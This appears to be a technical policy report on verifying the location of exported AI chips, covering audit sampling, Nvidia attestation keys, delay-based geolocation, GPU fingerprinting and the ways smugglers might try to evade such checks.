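Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips on a list is missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one. If 1 per cent are missing, the sample has to be 299 chips for the same chance. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample.

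CNAS wanted 90 per cent confidence of detecting the smuggling of 10,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster, out of one million exported. Because 10,000 is 1 per cent of the total, this takes about 229 checks. Repeating the checks every six months brings the total to about 460 a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If exports rise to ten million chips, 10,000 is only 0.1 per cent of them, and the programme needs about ten times as many checks.

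These figures hold only if the list is complete, because BIS cannot draw chips that a reseller never registered. The draw must also be random across the whole list, because BIS would learn nothing about other data centres by checking 59 chips from a single honest one. BIS could check risky buyers more often, as CNAS suggests, but it would then have to calculate the result for each group separately.

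Finally, the checker must not accept substitutes. If 5 per cent of chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance of detection falls to about 78 per cent if owners pass off substitutes for half of the missing chips, and to zero if they do so for all of them.

Finding one missing chip does not show how many others are missing, but a larger sample can give a range for the share missing. If 10 out of 300 sampled chips were missing, the true share would probably be between about 1.6 and 6 per cent.

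### The burden on owners

Data centres already replace chips that fail, so the extra work from return requests can be compared with the current replacement rate. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in Delta, a supercomputer system at the University of Illinois. Another version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), reports that operators replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Together, that is about 0.45 per cent of these chips a year.

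At this rate, operators of a fleet this size would replace about five chips a year. Under CNAS's one-in-2,000 programme, they would receive a return request about once every two years. This is a light burden, though the comparison with routine replacements is less favourable than CNAS expected in 2023, when it assumed about 5 per cent of chips would fail each year. The 0.45 per cent figure is based on only six replacements, in an academic system whose chips were busy about half the time or less. Commercial chips that run harder may fail more often.

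Removing a chip also interrupts the other chips in its server. Cui and colleagues describe a server that was out of service for 19 hours after a memory error, although nobody had to replace a chip. An owner with a 24-hour deadline might have to stop a customer's job to meet it. BIS could lend replacement chips, but the owner would still have to shut down the server to install them.

Return requests are much less practical for checking a single site. Drawing 59 chips from a fleet the size of Delta's would remove as many as its operators normally replace in twelve years, so an inspection makes more sense for a suspicious data centre.

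### The lesson from Iraq

The IAEA's early inspections focused on facilities that governments had declared. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA later began using a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect.

Chip inspectors could miss undeclared chips by checking only declared sites. If a company declares one data centre with 1,000 chips and secretly buys another 1,000 through an unregistered reseller, an inspection of the declared site will find nothing wrong. Investigators would need sales records, customs data, informants or online listings to find the undeclared chips.

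The comparison has limits, because a country can mine and enrich its own uranium but a smuggler cannot make an H100. If a registry listed every chip from the factory onwards, inspectors could detect diversion when a chip was missing from its declared site. They would not have to find the secret site, which is often in China, where inspectors cannot visit freely. But owners could hide diversion by reporting chips as broken. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would therefore require someone to verify that discarded chips are out of use.

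Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is plausible for a very large new building with its own power supply, but much less so for a few hundred smuggled servers in an existing facility. Satellite images also cannot show which chips are inside a building.

### Between checks

If BIS made one check per 2,000 chips each year, it would never examine most chips during their working lives. That rate may be enough to detect large-scale smuggling, but it will rarely catch a small diversion. A server can also pass an inspection and leave the country a month later.

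More frequent checks need more people. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal year 2024, including positions for other work. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the gap.

American officers also have no general right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. They need the owner's cooperation and usually the host government's consent. BIS can make access a condition of a licence, but that does not help with a buyer who never applied for one.

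Inspectors also need to know that the chip they are inspecting is the one on the list. CNAS proposes that staff plug returned chips into a scanner to read their identity, but most other checks rely on printed serial numbers and the owner's records. Someone who has sold the original server can still print its serial number on another one.

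## What trustless verification means and what it still trusts

Trustless verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the claimant's honesty. For an exported chip, the claimant is the owner. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur says that its server has never left the city. A delivery record that the company filled in itself is worthless if the company is lying. A timed and signed reply from the chip is better evidence because the company cannot forge the signature or make a signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner than physics allows. The verifier still has to trust others, including the chip's maker and whoever timed the reply.

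### Where the word comes from

The word "trustless" spread with the digital currency Bitcoin. In 2008 Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described a "system based on cryptographic proof instead of trust", in which users would not need a bank to vouch for a payment, and many writers later called such systems trustless. *Trust in blockchain-based systems* recounts the objection that users still had to trust software developers, network operators and currency exchanges in place of the bank. HackerNoon's *do trust models deserve their title* treats trustlessness as a matter of degree. An application is more trustless the less it relies on a specific actor to behave in a specific way, and no blockchain application is fully trustless.

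The objection applies more strongly to chips than to payments. A blockchain can check a payment against its own ledger, but a program that pays farmers after a drought needs an outside source to report the weather. Programmers call this source an oracle, and users have to trust it. A chip's location is also a fact about the outside world, and the oracles are the landmark servers, which time the chip's replies from known locations.

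Writers on AI agreements between states use similar terms with different meanings. "Low-trust" describes the relationship between the parties. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers rivals such as the United States and China, and assumes that one side may break the rules while the other uses the checks to steal secrets. A "mutually trusted" device or building is one that both sides accept as secure, such as a data centre where they can re-run samples of each other's work. "Privacy-preserving" verification limits what the verifier learns. An owner who tells BIS only which country its chips are in protects its privacy, but BIS must still trust that the owner is telling the truth.

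### The argument, premise by premise

To conclude from timed replies that a company's chips are all still in Malaysia, BIS has to accept five premises:

1. Each chip holds a secret key that exists nowhere else.
2. The manufacturer correctly recorded which key belongs to which chip.
3. No signal travels faster than light.
4. The landmark servers are where their operator says they are, and they report times honestly.
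5. The list of the company's chips is complete.

The key and the manufacturer's record establish which chip replied. The speed of light limits how far that chip can have been from the landmark servers. Together, these checks locate only one chip, so to conclude that no chip has left, BIS also needs the complete list of chips and a reply from every chip on it.

Verification relies on the chip's key staying secret. The owner is the most likely attacker, since it has the chip in hand and can take its time. If someone extracted the key from an H100 in Shenzhen, a machine in Kuala Lumpur could answer in its place, and its response times would look right. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured the H100's key, and new chips with better protection would probably take at least two years to develop. I think it is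 reasonable to assume the key is safe from a small reseller, but this is unproven against a state laboratory.

**The manufacturer's record.** Only the manufacturer, or someone with access to its systems, could falsify the record. Cloud companies already use Nvidia's keys to check their own machines, so they would probably have noticed widespread errors, but they would not notice a few false entries. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not finding diversion, because it earns money on a chip wherever the chip ends up. BIS could test the record by reading the keys of randomly chosen chips.

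Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to do without the manufacturer's key. Their program measures how long each part of a chip takes to reach different regions of memory, and the pattern serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint stayed almost unchanged through six hours at full load and distinguished two chips without error. But those chips were different products, and the paper relies on earlier research for distinguishing chips of the same model. Someone trustworthy must also record the original fingerprint. An owner who controls the software could perhaps send a stored pattern instead of a fresh measurement, and Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts.

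No signal can travel faster than light, but a verifier can apply this limit wrongly. Alpay and Alpay convert delay into distance at two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is roughly the speed in glass fibre. Microwave links are faster, so an owner with a private one could make a chip look up to a third nearer than it is. Because an owner can always delay a reply, timing can show that a chip is near but not that it is far away.

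**The landmark servers.** Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who controls a server can report false times. An operator can also mislead the verifier accidentally by registering a server in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay encountered what appears to be such a mistake when they located a rented Nvidia B200 using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one reported a time of less than a millisecond from a registered location too distant for a signal to have made the trip that quickly. They discarded it because it contradicted the others. The remaining 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. A bad device might not stand out if there were only three, and servers that reported false but consistent times would be harder to spot.

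A complete list of the AI chips that leave the factory is realistic because few companies make them. A current list of who holds them is much harder to keep, because it needs reports from resellers and help from foreign governments, which Avellar and Grunewald think may not be feasible everywhere. Coverage is still limited. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which data centres use to monitor their chips, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. There are about six times as many H200s in storage in Hong Kong alone.

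Even if BIS has a complete list of chips, an owner can prevent a chip from responding by unplugging it or blocking its connection. BIS therefore needs a rule that counts a missing response against the owner. It also needs a different check for data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. For these, the Chip Security Act would accept an on-site audit or a certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The certification is not trustless, because the company vouches for chips it controls.

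Under Nvidia's plans, several of the premises depend on trusting Nvidia. It installs the keys and keeps the record, and TRT World reports that it would also run the servers that time the replies. A single serious break-in at Nvidia could then undermine both the record and the timing. BIS could reduce this risk by having someone else run some of the servers.

It is also unclear how trustless Fleet Intelligence will be in practice. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will check location during audits. The tool supports attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity and state, on Blackwell and newer chips. It collects measurements from Hopper chips such as the H100 without attestation. Unless Nvidia adds other signed evidence, BIS would have to rely on software running on the owner's machine.

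### Whom each kind of evidence requires the verifier to trust

| Evidence of location | Must the verifier trust the owner? | Whom else must it trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping document | Usually, because the owner or its partners supply it | The seller and the carrier |
| Inspector's report | Little, if the inspector chooses and tests the machines | The inspector and whoever compiled the list |
| GPS reading | Yes, unless someone guards the receiver | The receiver's maker and the satellite operator |
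| Signed attestation | Not for identity, but it gives no location | The manufacturer |
| Timed signed reply | No, if the owner cannot extract the key | The manufacturer and the landmark servers' operator |

A chip's owner can falsify its GPS location. The receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, which the owner can drown out with false ones from a transmitter in the same room. The owner can also put the receiver in Kuala Lumpur and the chip somewhere else. A signed attestation doesn't show where the chip is, because the signature is just as valid in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur. Timing the signed reply adds information about the chip's distance.

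BIS benefits from using both inspectors' reports and timed replies because they depend on different people. Bribing an inspector doesn't make a distant chip reply any faster, and someone who hacks a landmark server still has to show an honest inspector a working machine.

### The dispute over backdoors

A foreign owner also has to trust the company that makes its chips, which is American and must obey American law. The owner cannot see most of what happens inside the chips, so if the company adds a feature that reports their location, the owner has to believe that the feature does nothing else.

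China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and give the United States access to secure Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, TRT World reports. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.

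Critics of the Chip Security Act compare it to the Clipper chip, an American device of the 1990s that encrypted private communications but had a built-in way for law enforcement to read them. Security experts warned that criminals and spies might exploit the same opening, and the government gave up the plan after a fierce backlash.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, rejects the comparison to the Clipper chip, which required new hardware, used secret algorithms and was meant to give the government access to private messages. It says a location check could come as a software update, would run under the owner's control and would have no access to the chip's computations. Companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

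The reply is convincing about what a location check needs, but less so about what the law would guarantee. CAIS Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* them. A foreign owner may also worry less about the software's first version than about a later update, which an American government might order for other reasons.

Nvidia first presented the location feature as an optional update for customers to install, and argued that software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. But on 30 November 2026 it said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence for Commerce Department audits. The Chip Security Act would go further and require chipmakers to track advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI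 chips*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. As of early December, it is not law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures will preserve global trust in American technology.

### Designs that expose the owner less

Engineers can remove some of the owner's reasons for concern without asking BIS to trust the owner, most simply by publishing the code. The program that Fleet Intelligence installs on a server only reads measurements, and it is open source, so the owner can see what it collects and sends. Publishing the code does not help a smuggler forge a reply, because the security depends on the secret key. But the owner still cannot read all the other code that runs on the chip.

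The owner can also start the check. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would ask the exporter or the user to have the chip contact the nearest landmark server, so no outsider would need standing access to the data centre. BIS would have to set a deadline, and the server would have to send a new random number for the chip to sign, so that the owner could not submit an old reply.

A less precise location reveals less about a sensitive site. CAIS Action Fund describes a check that places a chip within about 50 miles, and BIS could ask for even less detail, such as only the country. But BIS would then lose some ability to enforce the rules. Knowing only the country would not reveal a chip's move from one Malaysian data centre to another. Even a 50-mile circle around a data centre in Johor, at Malaysia's southern tip, includes Singapore, so the check might not show which country the chip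 is in.

Finally, the check can run separately from the owner's work, because the chip needs to sign a number and the verifier does not need to see the models or data on it. Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check requires, because data centres also use it to monitor the health of their chips. CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that power measurements could reveal when a company trains its models. An owner could reasonably ask for a version that reports only identity and location.

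### Checking parties who have not agreed to it

Much of the research on AI verification concerns agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite images and spying, from cooperative ones, in which a state tries to prove that it is keeping its promises. Cooperation gives the verifier far more access and information. Cankaya's design, for instance, assumes guarded buildings, sensors that the verifier installs, and records of everyone who enters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

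BIS can ask a lawful buyer for some of this, but it can't ask a data centre in Shenzhen that runs smuggled chips, and the chips there will not respond to verification requests.

Detection also deters a smuggler less than it deters a state. Cankaya uses a standard condition from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Suppose cheating would bring in $10 million and the chance of detection is 90 per cent. A state that would lose an agreement worth $1 billion has an expected loss of $900 million, so it has good reason to comply. The people behind a front company may lose only $1 million if they are caught and have to close it. Their expected loss is $900,000, so smuggling still pays unless prosecutors can reach them personally.

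Export enforcement is easier in one respect than verification between rival states, because BIS has to convince only itself. Rival states would each have to trust hardware from the other side, and Cankaya treats any processor that a state did not make itself as untrustworthy, even after inspection. American companies design most of the chips BIS wants to track, and BIS can require them to install and record the keys before a smuggler touches the hardware.

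## Establishing which chip is answering

A timed reply limits how far away the holder of the chip's secret key can be. If the owner has copied the key, the reply may come from a decoy computer instead of the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore pairs the distance estimate in a delay-based check with a cryptographic proof of identity.

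A serial number does not prove which chip is answering, because anyone who learns the number can send it. Mobile networks have the same weakness when they check each phone's unique number against a list of stolen phones. Attestation avoids this problem because the chip signs a message with a private key, without revealing the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia uses 384-bit keys for the H100. With the best known methods, an ordinary computer would need around 2^192 steps to work out the private key from the public one, so a forger has to attack the hardware instead.

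### From the factory to a signed reply

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the H100's security system by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. Together with Nvidia's own documentation, their analysis gives the following steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into each chip's fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that nobody can reset. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the key.
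2. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it. The certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed. It also takes measurements of the firmware and some important settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the underlying data.
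4. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, which engineers call a nonce.
5. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report. It signs the report with an attestation key derived from its built-in identity.
6. The verifier checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's certificate authority. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of those certificates.
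7. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release of its driver and firmware.

The root of trust is the protected hardware that holds the key and signs the report. The verifier cannot test this hardware remotely and trusts it because Nvidia built it.

If the report passes, the verifier knows that the holder of a particular genuine chip's key signed this nonce. The report does not identify the chip's owner or authorised site, so the verifier has to look those up in a registry.

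A failed check does not prove tampering. Some Hopper chips can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, but Nvidia warned that this repair changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. When the certificate check fails, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* distinguishes between expired, invalid and revoked certificates. An enforcer should ask the owner to explain a revoked certificate, but a chip with a good signature and unexpected measurements may only need a software update.

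A missing result may also be the fault of the verifier's suppliers. Intel runs an attestation service that forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's service for checking. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error, and if Nvidia's is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. BIS would need to rule out such failures before it counted a missing result against an owner.

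### Why the challenge must be new each time

An owner could record the chip's signed reply before sending the chip abroad. If BIS reused the nonce a month later, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could replay the recording, and the signature would be valid.

The nonce must also be hard to predict. If BIS used the date, an owner could have the chip sign every date for the next five years before selling it. A short random number would be almost as bad. A chip that signed ten nonces a second could sign all 65,536 possible 16-bit values in under two hours. With a 256-bit nonce, no one could prepare a useful share of the answers in advance.

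The revocation service's answer needs the same protection. Otherwise an owner could save an answer showing that the certificate was good and replay it after Nvidia had revoked the certificate. Nvidia's software therefore checks that the answer contains the nonce from the latest request.

A signature on a new nonce shows that the key is in use now, but not that it is nearby. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen and pass back a genuine signature. Forwarding adds delay, so the verifier has to time the reply as well as check the signature.

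### What runs on the chip and what runs on the host

The chip stores the key, takes the measurements and signs the report. Everything else on the owner's side happens on the host, which is the server's main processor and its software. Nvidia's driver on the host receives the verifier's request, passes it to the chip and sends back the report.

The owner controls the host and can use it to delay or block a reply, but cannot change a signed report without invalidating the signature. BIS therefore does not have to trust the host to learn whose key signed the report.

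BIS has to be careful about where the report is checked. Nvidia offers a remote attestation service and a local verifier that customers can run without an internet connection. The local verifier helps a customer check a rented GPU, but BIS cannot rely on it if the chip's owner runs it, because the owner could claim that the chip had passed. For a site without an internet connection, an auditor could take the signed report away and check it elsewhere, though this would not produce a meaningful response time.

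This division of work reflects the technology's original purpose. Nvidia developed attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that operates the server, so the customer needs assurance about the host as well as the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a 2026 test setup in which a remote party checks signed evidence from both before the GPU releases its session keys. An export check can be simpler if it only needs to establish which chip replied. Evidence about the host matters more when a verifier wants to know what programs are running.

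Outsiders cannot inspect the whole system, so a verifier has to take much of it on Nvidia's word. For example, Gu and colleagues could not determine for certain which of the H100's security processors performs attestation, because Nvidia's patents and a talk about the system differ on this point. They argue that this does not affect security because both processors are inside the protected part of the chip.

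### Support by chip generation

| Generation | What Nvidia provides | Usefulness for identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Authenticated and encrypted firmware, and a partial form of protected memory | Limited: absent from Nvidia's current list for confidential computing |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | A root of trust on the chip, a private key in fuses and measurements at start-up | Supports attestation, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it |
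| Blackwell (B200, B300) | The features of Hopper, plus encrypted links between GPUs | Supports attestation, and Fleet Intelligence uses it |

The A100's TPP of 4,992 puts it just inside the export controls. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* presented the A100's protected memory as a step towards full confidential computing. But Nvidia says it added the on-chip root of trust and attested start-up in Hopper, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists only Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips.

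Hopper matters more for enforcement because H100s and H200s appear in so many smuggling cases. TRT World reports that Nvidia planned to release its location feature for Blackwell first and was exploring ways to support Hopper and Ampere. Hopper chips already have the keys they need to prove their identity, so for them, at least, only the software seems to be missing.

Attestation may still be a burden for owners. Nvidia describes it on the H100 as part of the chip's confidential computing mode, which requires certain AMD or Intel host processors. An operator has to reset the GPU to switch the mode on. The chip then calculates as fast as before, but encryption limits transfers between the host and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second, by Nvidia's early measurements. If BIS required owners to keep H100s in this mode, some workloads would slow down. Switching it on only for checks would interrupt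 the chip's work each time.

Blackwell reduces some of this burden. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster way to encrypt traffic between the host and the GPU, though it requires a compatible host processor.

### How far to trust the key

Someone who physically has a chip may be able to extract or misuse its key, and research published since 2025 has weakened confidence in the protections against this.

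Nvidia does not claim to prevent every such attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing should resist, but put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. This limit is reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company, which is unlikely to take its own chips apart to steal the bank's data, but a smuggler has a much stronger motive to tamper with them.

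Gu and colleagues argue that attacks on the inside of the chip are difficult and have a high chance of permanently damaging it. Damage matters to a smuggler, who needs a copy of the key in the permitted country and a working chip in China. Suppose a chip sells in China for *m* times what the smuggler paid, and an attempt to extract its key ruins the chip with probability *q*. The smuggler can break even only if:

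(1 − *q*) × *m* ≥ 1

At 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the smuggler loses money if more than a third of attempts ruin the chip. At twice the price, the high end, the smuggler loses money if more than half do. Both thresholds are lower once the cost of the work is included. But a government that wants the chips for its own use may accept such losses, and a method that leaves the chip intact avoids them.

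Each chip has its own key, so extracting one does not expose the others. A smuggler who wanted to hide a thousand missing chips would need a thousand keys. The greater danger is a flaw shared by a whole generation of chips that lets an attacker easily misuse many keys.

### Limiting the damage from a copied key

A verifier can check whether the same chip identity is in use in two places. If a server near Kuala Lumpur and another near Shenzhen sign with the same key within a few milliseconds of each other, at least one of them does not contain the chip the key belongs to. But the user of a smuggled chip has no reason to respond to BIS, so the verifier will find the duplicate only if the chip has to identify itself for another purpose, such as when a customer in China uses Nvidia's remote attestation service. Nvidia could search the service's records for such conflicts. An inspector might also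 find a chip in one building while a server in another was signing with its key.

Once Nvidia knows that someone has copied a key, it can revoke the certificate, and the decoy will fail its next check. Revocation does not switch off the chip in Shenzhen, although the chip's users may lose confidential computing services that require a valid certificate. Revocation can also hurt an honest owner whose key someone stole. That owner would need another way to prove the chip's identity, such as an inspection.

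Revocation is much less practical if a flaw affects a whole generation of chips. Nvidia could revoke every certificate, but then honest owners' chips would fail verification too. If new firmware could fix the flaw, verifiers could instead reject reports that show the old version. If the flaw were in the hardware, they might have to rely on inspections until owners replaced the chips.

Better packaging could make key extraction harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the protections researchers have proposed. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes strong protection against tampering as an open challenge, especially when the attacker may be a state.

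*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that packaging need not stop every attack if it reliably shows that someone has opened it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. This standard is more realistic, but someone has to check the seal. An owner who expects no visit can break it and leave a decoy to answer the landmark servers, so evidence of tampering works best together with random inspections or return requests. New packaging also does little for chips already sold.

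### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Hardware fingerprints rely on small manufacturing differences that affect how fast parts of a chip run. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used these differences to tell nominally identical GPUs apart through a web browser, in order to track their users. A later version by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) also covers detecting spoofed devices.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the idea to export checks. Before a chip goes on sale, its maker would run a test program on it and record the resulting fingerprint. A landmark server would later have the chip run the program again, compare the result with the record and time the reply. An attacker could not read the fingerprint out of a fuse, because it comes from the physical behaviour of the whole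 chip.

A single fixed fingerprint would be as easy to replay as an old signature, so Tee and Happel's program takes a seed, a number that changes how the test runs. Many of the GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The seed determines which thread (a small stream of instructions) takes part on each unit and how long it waits before joining. The values the units read reflect the order in which they reached the counter, and this order differs between chips. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one list.

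Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each, with each of two seeds. This produced 480 fingerprints and took about 2.9 seconds per run. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and two as later checks. They measured the distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* by adding up the differences at each position in the list:

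distance = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The closest factory record came from the right chip in 98.8 per cent of checks (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100 per cent). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

The result is encouraging because all the chips were the same model, and a smuggler would probably choose a decoy of the same model. But 24 chips is a small sample. If 1.5 per cent of checks failed, which the interval for paired runs still allows, one round of checks on 100,000 chips that had not been swapped would produce 1,500 false alarms. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval, because repeated runs on 24 chips provide little information about how much other chips vary.

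### What a larger test would have to show

Tee and Happel want tests on more chips and seeds. Those tests should also measure a different kind of error. Tee and Happel asked which of 24 known chips had produced a fingerprint, but BIS would ask whether a fingerprint came from the chip that the owner named. BIS would therefore need a maximum distance beyond which it rejects a fingerprint. If the maximum is too low, BIS will reject honest chips, and if it is too high, BIS will accept decoys. To show with 95 per cent confidence that BIS would accept fewer than one decoy in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a false acceptance.

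The fingerprints also have to remain stable. Tee and Happel call for tests across a chip's working life, after transport and restarts, and at different temperatures. If a fingerprint changes gradually, the verifier might be able to correct for the change or record the fingerprint under several conditions.

Timing is a harder problem. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so an unexplained millisecond in a round trip can hide about 100 km of distance. If the 2.9-second run time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, that could hide 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. An owner might also hide distance by making the program run slightly faster. Tee and Happel recognise both risks but do not report how much the run time varied. The run time would have to vary by no more than about 0.03 per cent to keep the uncertainty to 100 km.

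They also need to show that an attacker cannot simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint in time. They expect this to take several rounds of experts trying to break the system, preferably with help from people who know the chip's design. They suggest developing many different test programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still be caught by a new one.

The records would also be slow to make and dangerous if stolen. Weekly checks over five years would require 260 seeds without reusing any. At eight runs per seed, Nvidia would spend about 100 minutes recording each chip's fingerprints before selling it. Anyone who stole the records could answer future challenges without the chip, whereas the public keys used in ordinary attestation are harmless if they leak.

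Inspectors could probably use fingerprints sooner than landmark servers could, because an inspector at the server does not have to work out its distance from the run time. The inspector could compare a chip's fingerprint with the factory record to check that the chip matched its serial number. Researchers would still have to show that the fingerprint survives shipping and years of heavy use.

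## Measuring how far away a chip can be

A signed reply identifies the chip that sent it, but not the chip's location. Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS, on which several later proposals build, groups location methods into three families. A device can work out its own position and report it, as a phone does with GPS. Someone can infer the position from network information, such as nearby cell towers, wifi routers or the device's internet address. Finally, landmark servers can time the device's replies.

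| Method | Typical accuracy | What a dishonest owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Position reported by the device (GPS) | 3 to 100 m | Feed the receiver false satellite signals, which cost about $200 in one demonstration |
| Position inferred from nearby networks | 50 to 500 m in cities | Use a proxy or imitate nearby transmitters, which cost under $120 in one demonstration |
| Delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Slow the reply down, but not make it arrive sooner than light allows |

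Results from the two accurate methods are easy to forge. IAPS thinks the methods may be good enough to check a closely supervised company that fears being caught, but not an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

GPS also works poorly in data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls, and that metal and radio interference inside make reception worse. A rooftop antenna would fix the reception but would give its own location rather than the chip's. Chips also have little room for a receiver.

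Europe's Galileo satellite system can authenticate its navigation data, which helps a receiver reject forged signals. A later IAPS proposal suggests using this at data centres near restricted borders, where delay measurements are least useful. Owners would have to install antennas, and an attacker might still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them.

Internet addresses can help find suspicious chips, but they can't prove that a chip is where it is supposed to be. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that databases place in China. Lava warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, with its traffic routed through China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra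 B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* adds that Lava could not say where the chips were. A smuggler would route traffic the other way, to make a server in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, starts a clock, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. Suppose the chip is a distance *d* away. The signal has to travel at least *d* in each direction, so at a top speed of *v* the journey takes at least 2*d*/*v*. The chip also needs some time to process the challenge and sign the answer. If the verifier knows that this always takes at least a certain time, it can subtract that time from the total:

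distance ≤ ½ × signal speed × (round-trip time − guaranteed processing time)

The limit holds even if the challenge and the reply take different routes, because neither route can be shorter than a straight line. It also needs only the landmark server's clock, so the owner gains nothing by changing the time on the chip.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, the physical limit. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of up to 100 km if the signal travelled through fibre, or 150 km if it travelled at the vacuum speed.

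A verifier who uses the 150 km figure doesn't need to know anything about the owner's network. The 100 km figure is based on fibre, which carries most internet traffic, but using it assumes that the owner has no microwave or satellite laser link.

The cautious figure produces larger circles, which are more likely to reach into a restricted country. After trying it on real ping times, IAPS thought that chips in permitted locations might fail the check more than half the time. Adding landmark servers would reduce these failures, because each chip would be closer to one.

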